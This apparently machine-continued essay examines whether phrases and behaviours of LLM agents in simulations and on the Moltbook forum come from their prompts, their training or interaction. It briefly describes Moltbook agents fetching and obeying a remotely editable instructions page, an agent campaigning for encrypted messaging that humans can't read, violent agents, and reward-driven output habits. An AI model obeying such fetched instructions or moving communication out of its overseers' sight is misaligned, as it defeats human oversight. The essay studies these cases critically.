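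Every town had a Mira and a Flora, so an investigator first has to find the right one. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026) and the American outlet SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* both place the pair in the mixed town, where Gemini ran both characters and seven agents died. *Altro che Bonnie e Clyde*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, places them in the Gemini town and has Flora voting herself out, which can't be right because all ten agents there survived. The company's summary confirms that Mira voted for her own removal. It quotes her diary, where she calls the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", but neither the summary nor the paper quotes the farewell.

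Neither the phrase "permanent archive" nor the word "permanent" appears in the prompts that Akkil and colleagues print. But their list of the most-used tools includes "publish_to_archive" and "search_archive", with no restriction on which agents can use them, so Mira's model very probably received the word "archive" as part of a tool's name. The residents used the word in their politics too, when survivors in the mixed town worked on a Chronicles Restoration Act that included archive obligations. Mira's line therefore uses a noun from the town's tools in an ordinary way of saying goodbye. Copeland is right about the sentence as a whole, as far as the printed prompts go, but wrong if he means that the prompts contributed nothing to it.

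The romance has a clearer source. Agents describe their relationships by choosing from 20 labels, including "romantic_partner", so the two agents used a category the system provided, as Il Giornale points out. The prompt also urges agents, in capital letters, to use physical interactions, and names hugging, kissing and flirting. Once an agent has assigned a label, the software puts it in that agent's prompt on every later turn, along with a level of trust and a reason, so after the first declaration Mira's prompt kept presenting Flora as her partner. The agents did choose each other, and nothing in the printed prompts pairs them.

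Similarly, the rules let residents vote to remove a resident. They don't suggest that a resident might vote for her own removal, so that part of the story can't be traced to the rules.

A complete check would need text that the paper leaves out. The template shows each agent's personality only as placeholders, such as "{trait_1}", and the paper never fills them in for Mira. An unofficial copy of the repository page for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* lists detailed profiles of all ten agents, with backstories, and a "foundational manifesto for all agents". It is unclear from the page whether the agents received the manifesto. The profiles or the manifesto could contain a line about permanence or about living on in a record.

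Mira could also have planted the phrase herself. Her prompt included her stored memories, summaries of past conversations, and a "soul", a list of core beliefs that she could add to and that overrode everything else. If she wrote about a permanent archive on day five, the software may have been repeating those words in her prompt ever since. The logs should show when "archive" first appeared in her text, and whether she had just used one of the archive tools.

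Copeland's other claim, that the line came from long-term autonomy, needs a comparison that nobody reports. An experimenter could give a fresh Gemini agent a partner, a quarrel and a removal vote on day one. If it wrote much the same farewell, the two weeks of autonomy weren't necessary. Renaming the tools would test whether the noun in the farewell came from a tool's name. If a tool called "publish_to_vault" led to "See you in the permanent vault", it did.

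### What identical prompts can show

Emergence World varied the model and kept the rest of the set-up nearly constant. Suppose an investigator runs the harbour town on two models with the same sheets, and the "tally" greeting appears in 62% of runs with one model and 5% with the other. The sheets can't explain this gap by themselves, because both models had them. But the first model still got "tally" from the keeper's sheet. Even when a fixed prompt can't explain the difference between towns, it can still explain what happened in each one.

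The same is true of the Anchor character in the real experiment. Every Anchor received the line recommending physical confrontations. Grok's Anchor threw punches on the first day, while Claude's threw none in 15 days. That is decent evidence that the models differ, but not that Grok is violent unprompted, since the difference may lie in how readily each model acts on such a line. Without the line, the two Anchors might behave alike.

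The prompts weren't quite identical, either. One line of the template reads "Your brain is powered by", followed by the model's name. If the software filled it in accurately, each agent's prompt named its real model, and a model trained on a lot of text about Grok and Claude might act to match its own reputation. Giving every agent the same invented model name would rule this out.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say the broad outcome was consistent, but they report figures from one representative run per town. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and the company says it isn't making causal claims about the models.

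Akkil and colleagues claim that agents take on the norms of those around them, which they call normative drift. Grok's agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, and the researchers suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. The role descriptions could also explain the difference. In the mixed town, Grok played only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. In its own town it also played Anchor and Flora, two of the three characters in the fight that the researchers excerpt from the first day. A fair comparison would include only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in both towns.

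The other example is Kade, the risk researcher, whom Claude played in both towns. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions among other Claude agents and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. If Kade had the same violation rate in both towns, and each action were independent, there would be a 26% chance of seeing no violations in the Claude town. It is stronger evidence that all ten agents in the Claude town committed no crimes.

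The circumstances of the three acts matter more than the rate. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade intimidated her once and stole from her twice. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. But Kade had the theft tool from the first day, along with a prompt that described theft as possible, illegal and risky. Retaliation explains the episode without any learning. To show that stealing spread between agents, the experimenters would need Claude agents that began to steal after seeing thefts, without having been robbed themselves.

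### A scripture and a hard-to-read language

In TerraLingua, another simulated world of language-model agents, the experimenters planted a scripture. Agents who quote it are repeating seed material, but if they meet around it, argue about its meaning or write commentaries, those practices may be their own, unless the scripture itself calls for them. As with Isabella's party, planting a known text also makes it easier to measure how information spreads, provided that only some agents have access to it at the start. Comparing this world with one given an equally long text on a mundane subject, such as drainage, would show how much of the effect comes from the text being scripture.

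Reports from Emergence World 2, the follow-up to the five towns, describe agents writing in language that people find hard to read. Some of this language had already appeared in the first experiment, where the welcome letter for Lux says that the newcomer will raise the town's "Byzantine fault tolerance", a computing term for a system's ability to keep working when some of its parts send false information. The printed prompts don't contain the term, so it probably came from the model's training. An unfamiliar expression may be ordinary jargon used in an unusual context.

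The first experiment's prompt could also have encouraged a clipped style, because it warns agents that empty talk reduces their energy and influence. If the follow-up kept that warning, deleting it would be an obvious first ablation. Even if humans can't read the messages, the agents may not have developed a private code. To check, an experimenter could give the messages to new agents that run on the same model but have no history in the town. If the new agents understand the messages as well as the residents do, the residents are probably using a style that the model already had.

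### Measuring coordination

The strongest case for emergence in groups of models doesn't depend on odd phrases. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents play a game in which each agent guesses a number, and the group succeeds when the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk to each other and learn only whether their total was too high or too low. If they all respond to "too low" by raising their guesses, the total overshoots, so they do better if some adjust and others repeat their last guess.

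Riedl measured coordination with mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One of his tests asks whether the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members do separately:

Ψ = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) + I(X₂,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) + …]

V is the group's result, each X is one agent's behaviour, t is the current round, and I is mutual information. A positive Ψ means the group's present state carries information about its next state that the individual agents, added together, can't account for. A zero or negative Ψ is harder to interpret, because information shared by several agents is subtracted more than once.

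Synergy is information that exists only in a combination of sources. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the next result is 1 only if they picked differently. You can predict the result exactly if you know both picks, but no better than chance if you know only one, so the pair carries one bit of synergy.

Riedl randomly assigned groups to three conditions. Control groups had only the game's instructions. In the second, each agent also had a persona. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do, which Riedl treats as a prompt for theory of mind (reasoning about what others think).

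The control groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. With personas, agents settled into stable differences tied to their identities. With the added instruction, those differences also became complementary, so the agents' guesses combined to approach the target. The results held across several measures and did not appear in baselines without coordination.

This is good evidence for an emergent practice. Riedl told the agents to consider one another but not who should guess high and who low, and they had no way to agree on that by talking. Because he assigned the conditions at random, he can also say that the prompts caused the change. He concludes that prompt design can turn a collection of agents into a coordinated group. The prompt is therefore part of the explanation, and his results don't support the claim that such groups coordinate without being told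 to think about each other.

TRAILS, a 2026 paper, shows that small changes to the design of an agent simulation can alter its outcomes, and argues for robustness audits on that basis. If a minor edit can reverse a result, one set of prompts can't support a general claim about how groups of models behave, however carefully the experimenter measures the behaviour.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different changes. Riedl changed what the agents were supposed to think about, so an effect on coordination is the finding. An audit changes details that shouldn't matter, such as phrasing or the order of the rules. If "think about what other agents might do" produces complementary roles and "consider how the others may act" doesn't, the result depends on the exact wording. The result comes from the underlying idea if five phrasings all produce those roles. Riedl's several measures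 and baselines guard against errors in the analysis, not against accidents of wording.

Auditing Emergence World with five phrasings of the prompt in five towns would take 25 runs of up to 15 days. A shorter test could cover just the first day in the Grok town, where violence began within hours and five agents had committed violations by the end of the day. Running that day again twenty times, with and without the line about physical confrontations, would show how much of the fighting started with Anchor's role description.

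## What Moltbook's agents were told and what they said

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened at the end of January 2026. Within days, the agents were posting about their own consciousness, a lobster-themed religion and secret languages. These posts are harder to trace to prompts than those in Emergence World, whose researchers wrote a single set of prompts and published most of it. Thousands of people set up their own Moltbook agents, and outside readers can't see the prompts they wrote. But Moltbook's instruction file is public, so readers can at least compare it with the posts.

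### How an agent comes to post

Matt Schlicht built Moltbook for agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joins. Its owner sends it a link to Moltbook's SKILL.md, and the agent follows the instructions there to register. The owner then posts on Twitter to confirm that the account is theirs. After that, the agent can post, comment and vote in topic forums called submolts.

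OpenClaw wakes the agent at intervals to work through a task list called HEARTBEAT.md, so the owner doesn't have to be present. SKILL.md has the agent add a task to this list: if at least four hours have passed since it last checked Moltbook, fetch a page of instructions from the Moltbook website and follow them. Whoever runs the site can therefore change what all these agents read by editing one page. ClawHub's *Moltbook*, a copy of SKILL.md in a public library of OpenClaw skills, carries a security notice that lists this as a risk. Such edits also make phrases harder to trace, because an investigator needs the page as it stood on the day of the post.

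SOUL.md describes the agent's personality. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) quotes some of its standard principles, including "have opinions" and "be genuinely helpful". Owners can rewrite the file, but all agents with an unedited copy receive the same lines.

People disagree about how much these files determine what agents say. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the owner determines what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. That is too strong as a general rule, and the same paper accepts that some owners give their agents a lot of latitude. The economist Alex Imas, by contrast, told DW that owners told their bots to join but not what to post, apart from a few who were marketing products. He may be right about what most owners typed, but SKILL.md also lists ideas to try, including "Start discussions about AI topics".

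### Rival readings of the first weeks

*Agents in the Wild*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, covers 27,269 agents over nine days. It reports that they "spontaneously" developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. It also calls their interaction "structurally hollow", since 88.8% of comments were shallow and only 4.1% of ties ran in both directions. These findings are hard to reconcile, because an organised religion needs members who act together, and these agents rarely answered each other. The data also can't establish that the behaviour was spontaneous, because they cover posts and comments but not the owners' files.

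Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, gave Fortune (2026) a simpler explanation. The models were trained on Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent posting on a Reddit-like forum writes Reddit-style comments with AI tropes.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with. The paper attributes how each agent's posts developed to its underlying model or its initial prompt. This fits the evidence but leaves open which of the two is responsible.

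Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, hold that public traces alone can't show how much of the activity came from human prompting and how much from agent autonomy, and they avoid claims about where any post came from. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues instead that the timing of posts can separate the two, and concludes that humans drove nearly all the material that made headlines.

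Some of the posts may not have come from a model. Li recounts that the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that a person could use the open database to post as any agent.

### Measuring regularity

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. The method assumes that an agent on a schedule posts at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent now and then makes the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

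coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

The coefficient of variation is about 0.1 for an agent with intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours, and well above 1 for an agent with intervals of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours.

The calculation needs at least five posts, and only 9,838 accounts, fewer than one in five, had that many. Of these, 15.3% had a coefficient below 0.5, and Li calls them autonomous. Another 54.8% had a coefficient above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human influence. The remaining 29.9% fell between.

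The measure can misclassify an agent that runs without human intervention. According to Li, an agent decides at each wake-up whether to post. If it wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time, its coefficient is about 0.71, which puts it in the middle group. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

The accounts that Li calls autonomous also post too often for the four-hour schedule. Their median was 11.3 posts a day, or about one every two hours. An agent that checks Moltbook every four hours does so only six times a day. Posting twice at each check wouldn't explain the regularity either, since the intervals would then alternate between short and long. Many of these accounts probably run on some other timer. A person may have written a script that automatically posts content they chose every two hours.

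In one extreme case of automation, Li concludes that a single person controlled four accounts. They produced 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. These made up about a third of all the comments collected in the first part of the study. When two of the four accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Their comments were nevertheless more varied than usual.

### What timing can't show about words

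Li's method can classify an agent as autonomous even when its owner planted the phrases it uses. For example, an owner might write "You are a prophet of the deep" in SOUL.md and then leave the agent alone overnight. If the agent preaches every four hours, its coefficient will be close to zero, and the method would classify it as autonomous.

It is also easy to credit an owner with words the owner didn't supply. Agents are told in SKILL.md that their owners can ask them to post at any time, and one of the file's sample requests is "Post about what we did today". An owner who sends requests like this at odd hours makes the agent's timing irregular without supplying any of the words.

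The coefficient also describes an account's whole history, so it can't show who was behind a particular post. An owner may have typed a famous post into an otherwise regular account.

If irregularly timed posts were more often written by humans, their content might show it. Li searched the posts for promotional words, signs of a completed task and forced talk about being an AI, and found no significant association with timing (P = 0.20, meaning that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong one time in five). Timing also had no significant association with the type of Twitter account that owned the agent (P = 0.42).

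Li argues that timing and content therefore capture separate kinds of human involvement. That could be true, since a person may schedule advertising or prompt a thoughtful post at midnight. But then neither source supports the timing measure, and Li accepts that there were no posts of known origin to check it against.

### The shutdown

Li instead relies on evidence from a shutdown. A security breach took Moltbook offline at the end of January, and when it came back on 3 February, every agent's access token had been reset. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as confirmation that humans are behind irregular accounts.

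The study gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but its stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. The 36.9% also conflicts with the 54.8% reported for all classifiable accounts. Using the higher figure leaves a smaller gap.

Li also gives two accounts of who came back first. In one, irregular accounts returned first because their owners were there to log them back in. In the other, scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human operators did. If every token was reset, the scheduled agents needed their owners too, so an early return shows that an owner was paying attention that day, but not that the owner was writing the posts.

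The calculation may have produced much of the result. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, with ten posts before the shutdown and ten after, a single 44-hour gap between them raises its coefficient from 0 to about 1.5, so it counts as irregular. Li describes removing intervals of less than a second but doesn't mention correcting for the shutdown. Accounts that came back within hours had often been active before it, so many would have had this gap and looked irregular whether or not a human was involved.

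The results for shorter periods are consistent with this. In the four days from 3 February, 47.9% of active accounts were regular, and in the next four days 39.3% were, compared with 15.3% over the full fortnight. As Li points out, short periods also make accounts look more regular for other reasons, so the gap is probably only part of the explanation. Recalculating without the gap would show how much it explains.

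### Six themes and their first posts

Li then searched for keywords from six themes that had drawn attention, found the earliest match for each, and checked how regularly its author posted. Li also compared how common each theme was before the breach and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Share of content before and after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Human |
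| Crustafarianism, the lobster religion | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 0.43% to 0.06% | Human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Not classified | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is very weak evidence of where the themes came from. Only four of the six accounts that started the themes could be classified, and only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts are regular. Four picked at random from that group would include no regular account about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

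The keywords are also broad. The ones for hostility to humans include "humans are", which also matches "humans are kind". The ones for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the first post they matched was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Language models are trained on this sort of writing and produce it easily, though Li considers the post too sophisticated for "an untrained system".

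Under Li's rule, a theme counts as human if its first author was irregular or if its share fell by more than half after the restart. The second condition assumes that a theme shrinks because people stopped promoting it. Yet promotional content grew over the same period, from 20.1% to 28.0% of posts, which Li attributes to people with something to sell coming back fastest. Casual social posts fell by 59.8%. A theme's share could also have fallen because the mix of posts changed or the joke got old.

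SKILL.md could also have planted the theme of consciousness. ClawHub's copy explains the forum's search function with the sample query "What do agents think about consciousness?" and describes a sample forum as a place for agents to "share musings". Moltbook's *SKILL.md*, a simpler and probably earlier copy from another skill library, includes the phrase about musings but not the query. The query may therefore have been added too late to prompt the first consciousness post on 28 January, but it could have encouraged some of the thousands that followed.

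### How the study changed in five days

The first version, which Li posted on 7 February, covers 91,792 posts by 22,020 agents. In its abstract, Li reports that the timing signal "converges with" independent evidence from content, ownership and networks. In the second version, dated 12 February, Li reports no association between the timing signal and content or ownership, and relies on the shutdown instead.

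The verdicts also changed between versions. The first version traces three themes to irregular accounts, calls one mixed and leaves two unclassified for lack of posts. The second counts four themes as human. The fourth is hostility to humans, which Li reclassified because it declined after the restart, even though the timing of the account that first posted about it was still mixed.

Between the versions, Li stopped counting comments when computing the coefficient, which lowered the share of regular accounts. The 87.7% from the shutdown test is still the same in both, so it may be left over from the earlier calculation. Li also says in one place that model-based ratings of the posts are unavailable for the larger dataset, and in another that they are complete. In an author's note, Li says that the work took less than three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain. The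 collection of posts and the counts of phrases are still useful, but the split between autonomous and human-influenced accounts shouldn't be relied on much.

### "My human"

"My human", the agents' term for their owners, is the most common possessive on Moltbook and the best example of a planted phrase. Willison quotes a post from the first days in which an agent wrote "my human gave me hands" after getting control of its owner's phone. Out of context, the phrase sounds like a new social category the agents had invented, or perhaps a joke at their owners' expense.

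Li writes that the exact phrase "my human" appeared in SKILL.md, in prompts such as "share something you helped your human with today". But the wording Li quotes is "your human". Neither of the two public copies of the file contains "my human" or the prompt about helping. That prompt may have been in another version, or on the page that agents fetch at each check.

Even so, Li is probably right about the source. Both copies use "your human" five times, counting a heading, and also refer to other agents and "their humans". An agent that reads "Send your human the claim_url" and later writes about the same person will naturally change "your" to "my". The file supplied the unusual use of "human" to mean "owner", but searching it for the exact phrase "my human" would miss the connection.

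The file's suggested topics explain much less. Li counted posts that matched three of them: life as an agent, advice on a tricky problem, and help given to a human. Together these made up 2.46% of all posts, and posts about helping a human made up 0.33%. "My human" appeared in 17.2% of content before the breach and 4.4% after the restart, so even the lower figure is more than ten times the share of posts about helping a human. Most agents that used the phrase seem to have picked up the noun from the file and used it when writing about subjects of their own choosing.

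Of the three parts of an emergence claim, the wording was largely planted, the agent or its owner often chose what to write about the human, and there is little evidence of spread. Every agent that joined in the usual way had read "your human" before its first post, so it didn't need to learn the phrase from another agent, though reading it in hundreds of posts presumably reinforced it.

Li suggests that "my human", a phrase from a permanent file, became much rarer because the shutdown temporarily disrupted the platform's suggestions. That is hard to accept, because agents posting after the restart were using a working platform and could still read the file. The drop in casual social posts is a better explanation, since stories about an agent's owner belong there. But it doesn't account for the whole decline, because social posts fell to about 40% of their former share, while "my human" fell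 to about 26% of its former share.

The phrase has other possible sources. People have long written jokes online in which a cat complains about "my human", and a model's training data will include many of them. Researchers can also plant the phrase. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) usefully asks owners how they instruct their agents. But one of its questions for the agents begins "How does your human shape what you post", so an agent that answers with "my human" is repeating the question's wording.

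Moltbook could largely settle where the phrase "my human" comes from by giving half of its new agents a version of SKILL.md that says "your keeper" instead of "your human". If those agents wrote about "my keeper" from their first post, the noun came from the file. If they then drifted to "my human" after a week on the forum, that would be good evidence that agents also pick up wording from each other.

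### The Church of Molt

Crustafarianism began on 29 January with a post announcing, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Li sees "the hallmarks of human creative composition" in the absurd tone, the specific numbers and the religious language. This stylistic judgement is weak because current models write mock scripture with numbered seats whenever it fits the context.

The vocabulary has a nearer source in OpenClaw's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and in SKILL.md. Both copies of that file call the forum's members "moltys", use a lobster emoji, and include a sample agent named "ClawdClawderberg" and a sample code, "reef-X4B2". An agent asked to invent a religion after reading this would already have "molt" and "claw" in its context, and crustaceans follow from those words by semantic leakage. Neither copy mentions a church, a prophet or scripture. Those ideas came from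 the model, the founding agent's SOUL.md or that agent's owner, and it isn't possible to tell which from the posts.

Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* that the owner of the agent that founded the religion described it as "self organizing" and said it happened "while I slept". If that is true, the owner wasn't prompting the agent live during those hours, but could still have written a file for it before going to bed, since the scheduled wake-ups are meant to let agents act while their owners sleep. Alexander suspects some human help because this religion lasted, while most of the others on the forum faded quickly.

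Whether it was a religion in practice is a separate question, and Alexander proposes judging such claims by their causes and effects outside the forum. For example, if a creed forbade using tools on the Sabbath, the test would be whether its followers stopped using tools in their ordinary work. The first 64 agents to join became prophets and could write verses, so they at least shared a practice of writing. But the founder had set up that practice, so the best candidate for emergent behaviour is the other agents' willingness to join. To test this, an investigator would need to know how many of the prophets had been told to join by their owners.

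The scare about secret communication shows how much an owner's interests can explain. An agent called Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents that humans couldn't read. Alexander found that its owner had made the messaging app it recommended, ClaudeConnect. The campaign looks much less like a conspiracy when read with the agent's public profile, which *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reproduces and which states that the agent helps others connect securely through that app.

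An outside record can support an agent's story without showing where the agent got it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Alexander describes an agent called Emma whose anecdote seemed to predate OpenClaw. When other agents doubted the story, Emma pointed to a Reddit comment by its owner. Alexander's account confirms that the comment existed, was eight months old and included the name "Emma". The agent probably hadn't made the story up, but Alexander couldn't tell whether it had some record of the event or whether the owner had suggested the post.

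### A prayer-time assistant

AI-Noon's owner uses it for reminders of Islamic prayer times. On Moltbook, it writes as a Muslim jurist and comments on current issues, drawing on Islamic philosophy. Alexander describes the agent as having "taken on" this personality, and it may have. A model given the job of tracking prayer times could extend it into a jurist's voice, much as GPT-4o gave a child named Coral a basket for seashells. Or the owner may have written "You are a scholar of Islamic law" in SOUL.md. The posts would look the same whether the owner planted the persona or only its subject.

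The forum's best candidate for an idea that passed from one agent to another also involves AI-Noon. Eudaemon_0 published a post applying ikhlas and riya, Islamic terms for sincerity and showing off, to agents, and then brought up ikhlas so often that Alexander calls it a monomania. Ikhlas rarely comes up in talk about software, Eudaemon_0's profile has nothing to do with Islam, and the agent named a private conversation with AI-Noon as a source. Eudaemon_0's owner could have suggested the topic, but there is no sign of that.

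Alexander guesses that ClaudeConnect kept AI-Noon's messages in Eudaemon_0's prompt permanently. If so, the word ikhlas was in the prompt for every later post, which is enough to explain the repetition. He knew of no other agent that had taken up an idea this way, which fits the low rate of adaptation that Li, Li and Zhou measured. An August 2026 study also found that attempts to spread ideas between agents probably failed.

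An observer can't trace the words much further without the agents' files, which seldom become public unless something goes wrong, as with the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer. Experimenters can write the files themselves, as in a 2026 field study that varied SOUL.md. Varying the file is a better basis for tracing words than posting times are.

For AI-Noon, the experiment would need three groups of new agents on the same model. The first would be told only to announce prayer times, the second would be given the same job and a line saying they are jurists, and the third would be told to announce train times. If the first group began issuing legal opinions as often as the second, AI-Noon could have started acting as a jurist without its owner writing that role into its file.

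## Phrases that come from training when the prompt is clean

An investigator who checks every file an agent read and finds nothing like the phrase can't yet call it emergent, because it may have come from the model's training. OpenAI documented a case of this in 2026, after several of its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and the numbers didn't look alarming at the time.

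The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and goblins were especially common for those who had chosen "Nerdy". That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The ratio of mentions per response is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.68 / 0.342 ≈ 78

so Nerdy responses contained on average about 78 times as many goblins as the others.

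The Nerdy system prompt was an obvious possible source of the word "goblin". In the excerpt OpenAI published, it tells the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor, to undercut pretension with playful language, and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It doesn't mention goblins or any other creature. The excerpt has two gaps, so the word could be in the full prompt, but OpenAI had little reason to cut it from an article about where the word came from.

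OpenAI then examined its reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The researchers compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. One of the scores, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to be higher for answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

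The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward didn't explain the goblins in other conversations. The researchers therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. This is compatible with the 78-fold gap. If the rates start at 78 and 1 per 10,000 responses and both triple, they end at 234 and 3, which is still a 78-fold gap.

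Later training can reinforce such a habit if it reuses the model's own answers as examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overrepresented. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

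OpenAI doesn't report the direct test, which would be retraining the same model without the reward, and says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred. The explanation is still convincing, because the production counts, the reward scores and the training curves all support it. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a small-scale parallel in a model trained by reinforcement learning to write small software tools. Tools with several helper functions scored well at training steps 3 to 5. At step 6, the model was writing elaborate helpers even where this left no function with the required name, which broke the tool.

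### What each method would have missed

The Nerdy excerpt doesn't mention goblins, so an investigator who stopped there might conclude that the model invented them spontaneously. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same word search would lead an investigator to blame the prompt wrongly. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* quotes a line in the agent's instructions that forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. A ban can plant the thing it forbids, so it would be reasonable to suspect this line, but OpenAI added it in response to goblins that employees had already noticed.

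OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without any instruction line containing "goblins", so users can run that ablation themselves. OpenAI gives no counts for the versions with and without those lines.

An ablation of the Nerdy prompt would have shown a large effect, because mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when OpenAI retired the personality. But the prompt was only part of the cause. It acted on a model that training had already rewarded for mentioning goblins, which an investigator could miss by looking only at the ablation. Running the same prompt on a model that never received the reward would separate the two causes. The ablation would have been impossible in GPT-5.5, which had no Nerdy prompt to delete.

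The 78-fold gap does not come from an ablation either, so it may partly reflect what users ask about. People who pick a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, where goblins are relevant to the answer.

A training audit would have found the reward and the fine-tuning examples only if the auditors knew which word to look for. Training data contains many unusual words that never become habits of the model. OpenAI's audit started with "goblin" because users and staff had noticed it in the output.

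The same thing can happen in role-play. According to Mint, people who ran OpenClaw agents with chosen personas saw them mention goblins more and more without being told to. If the harbour town ran on GPT-5.5, its residents might start blaming a goblin for leaks in the sea wall. The character sheets wouldn't mention goblins, and in the logs the word would seem to pass from one resident to the next, although each could have come up with it alone. Counting "goblin" in the same model's unrelated writing would reveal the habit.

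Futurism's *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins* describes a similar fixation in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which brought up the cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. The article attributes such quirks, including the goblins, to the huge body of text that models learn from, but OpenAI's findings point to a reward as the source of the goblins. The references to Fisher could have come from either the training text or a reward.

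### A convention among 24 agents

Training can supply a practice as well as a word, and the dispute over the naming game centres on this possibility. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) describes the original experiment. Populations of 24 agents, all running on the same model, played in random pairs, with each agent choosing one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each prompt listed the letters in random order and gave the agent's last five interactions, but didn't mention a population.

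In experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, the population settled on a single letter with all four models tested. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters. The researchers conclude that the conventions arose spontaneously.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how a population can come to favour one letter when its agents start with no preference. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time when they had no history, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one interaction, they repeated their letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if it had failed.

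If the agents had followed that rule exactly and considered only their latest round, the population could never have reached agreement. When a Q player meets an M player, both switch, so there is still one of each. Longer histories must therefore matter, and agents with longer histories treated the two letters differently. Among agents that had matched once and then failed, Q players switched to M 93.6% of the time, while M players switched to Q only 84.1% of the time. When two such agents meet, one playing Q and the other M, the number of M players rises by about 0.1 on average, so M tends to win over many meetings.

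So "unbiased" here means unbiased before the agent has any history. A single agent given a handwritten history would presumably favour M too. Interaction creates the histories, but the tendency to favour M in response to them is already in the model. In a further test, a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning also started out neutral between two random strings and had a strong bias by the second interaction, which makes pretraining a likely source.

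### The objections and the reply

One of Barrie and Törnberg's two objections is that the experiment's code cuts an agent's list of words to the matched word after each success, which makes further matches more likely by construction. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the game, and that the interesting question is how pairs that first agree on different words come to share a single word.

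Such a rule seems unlikely to have dictated the agents' choices, because the paper describes prompts that list every letter each time. Some Llama 3.1 populations also abandoned the weaker letter after agreeing on it, with nobody pushing them to. Agents restricted to their last match couldn't have done that.

In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the model, rather than a fixed rule, decides whether the listener narrows its vocabulary to one word. The listener's prompt contains the words it knows and a proposed word, and the model answers yes or no. It can reject a word it knows, or accept an unfamiliar one and discard all the others. The fixed rule allows neither, so how often the model does either shows how much it contributes.

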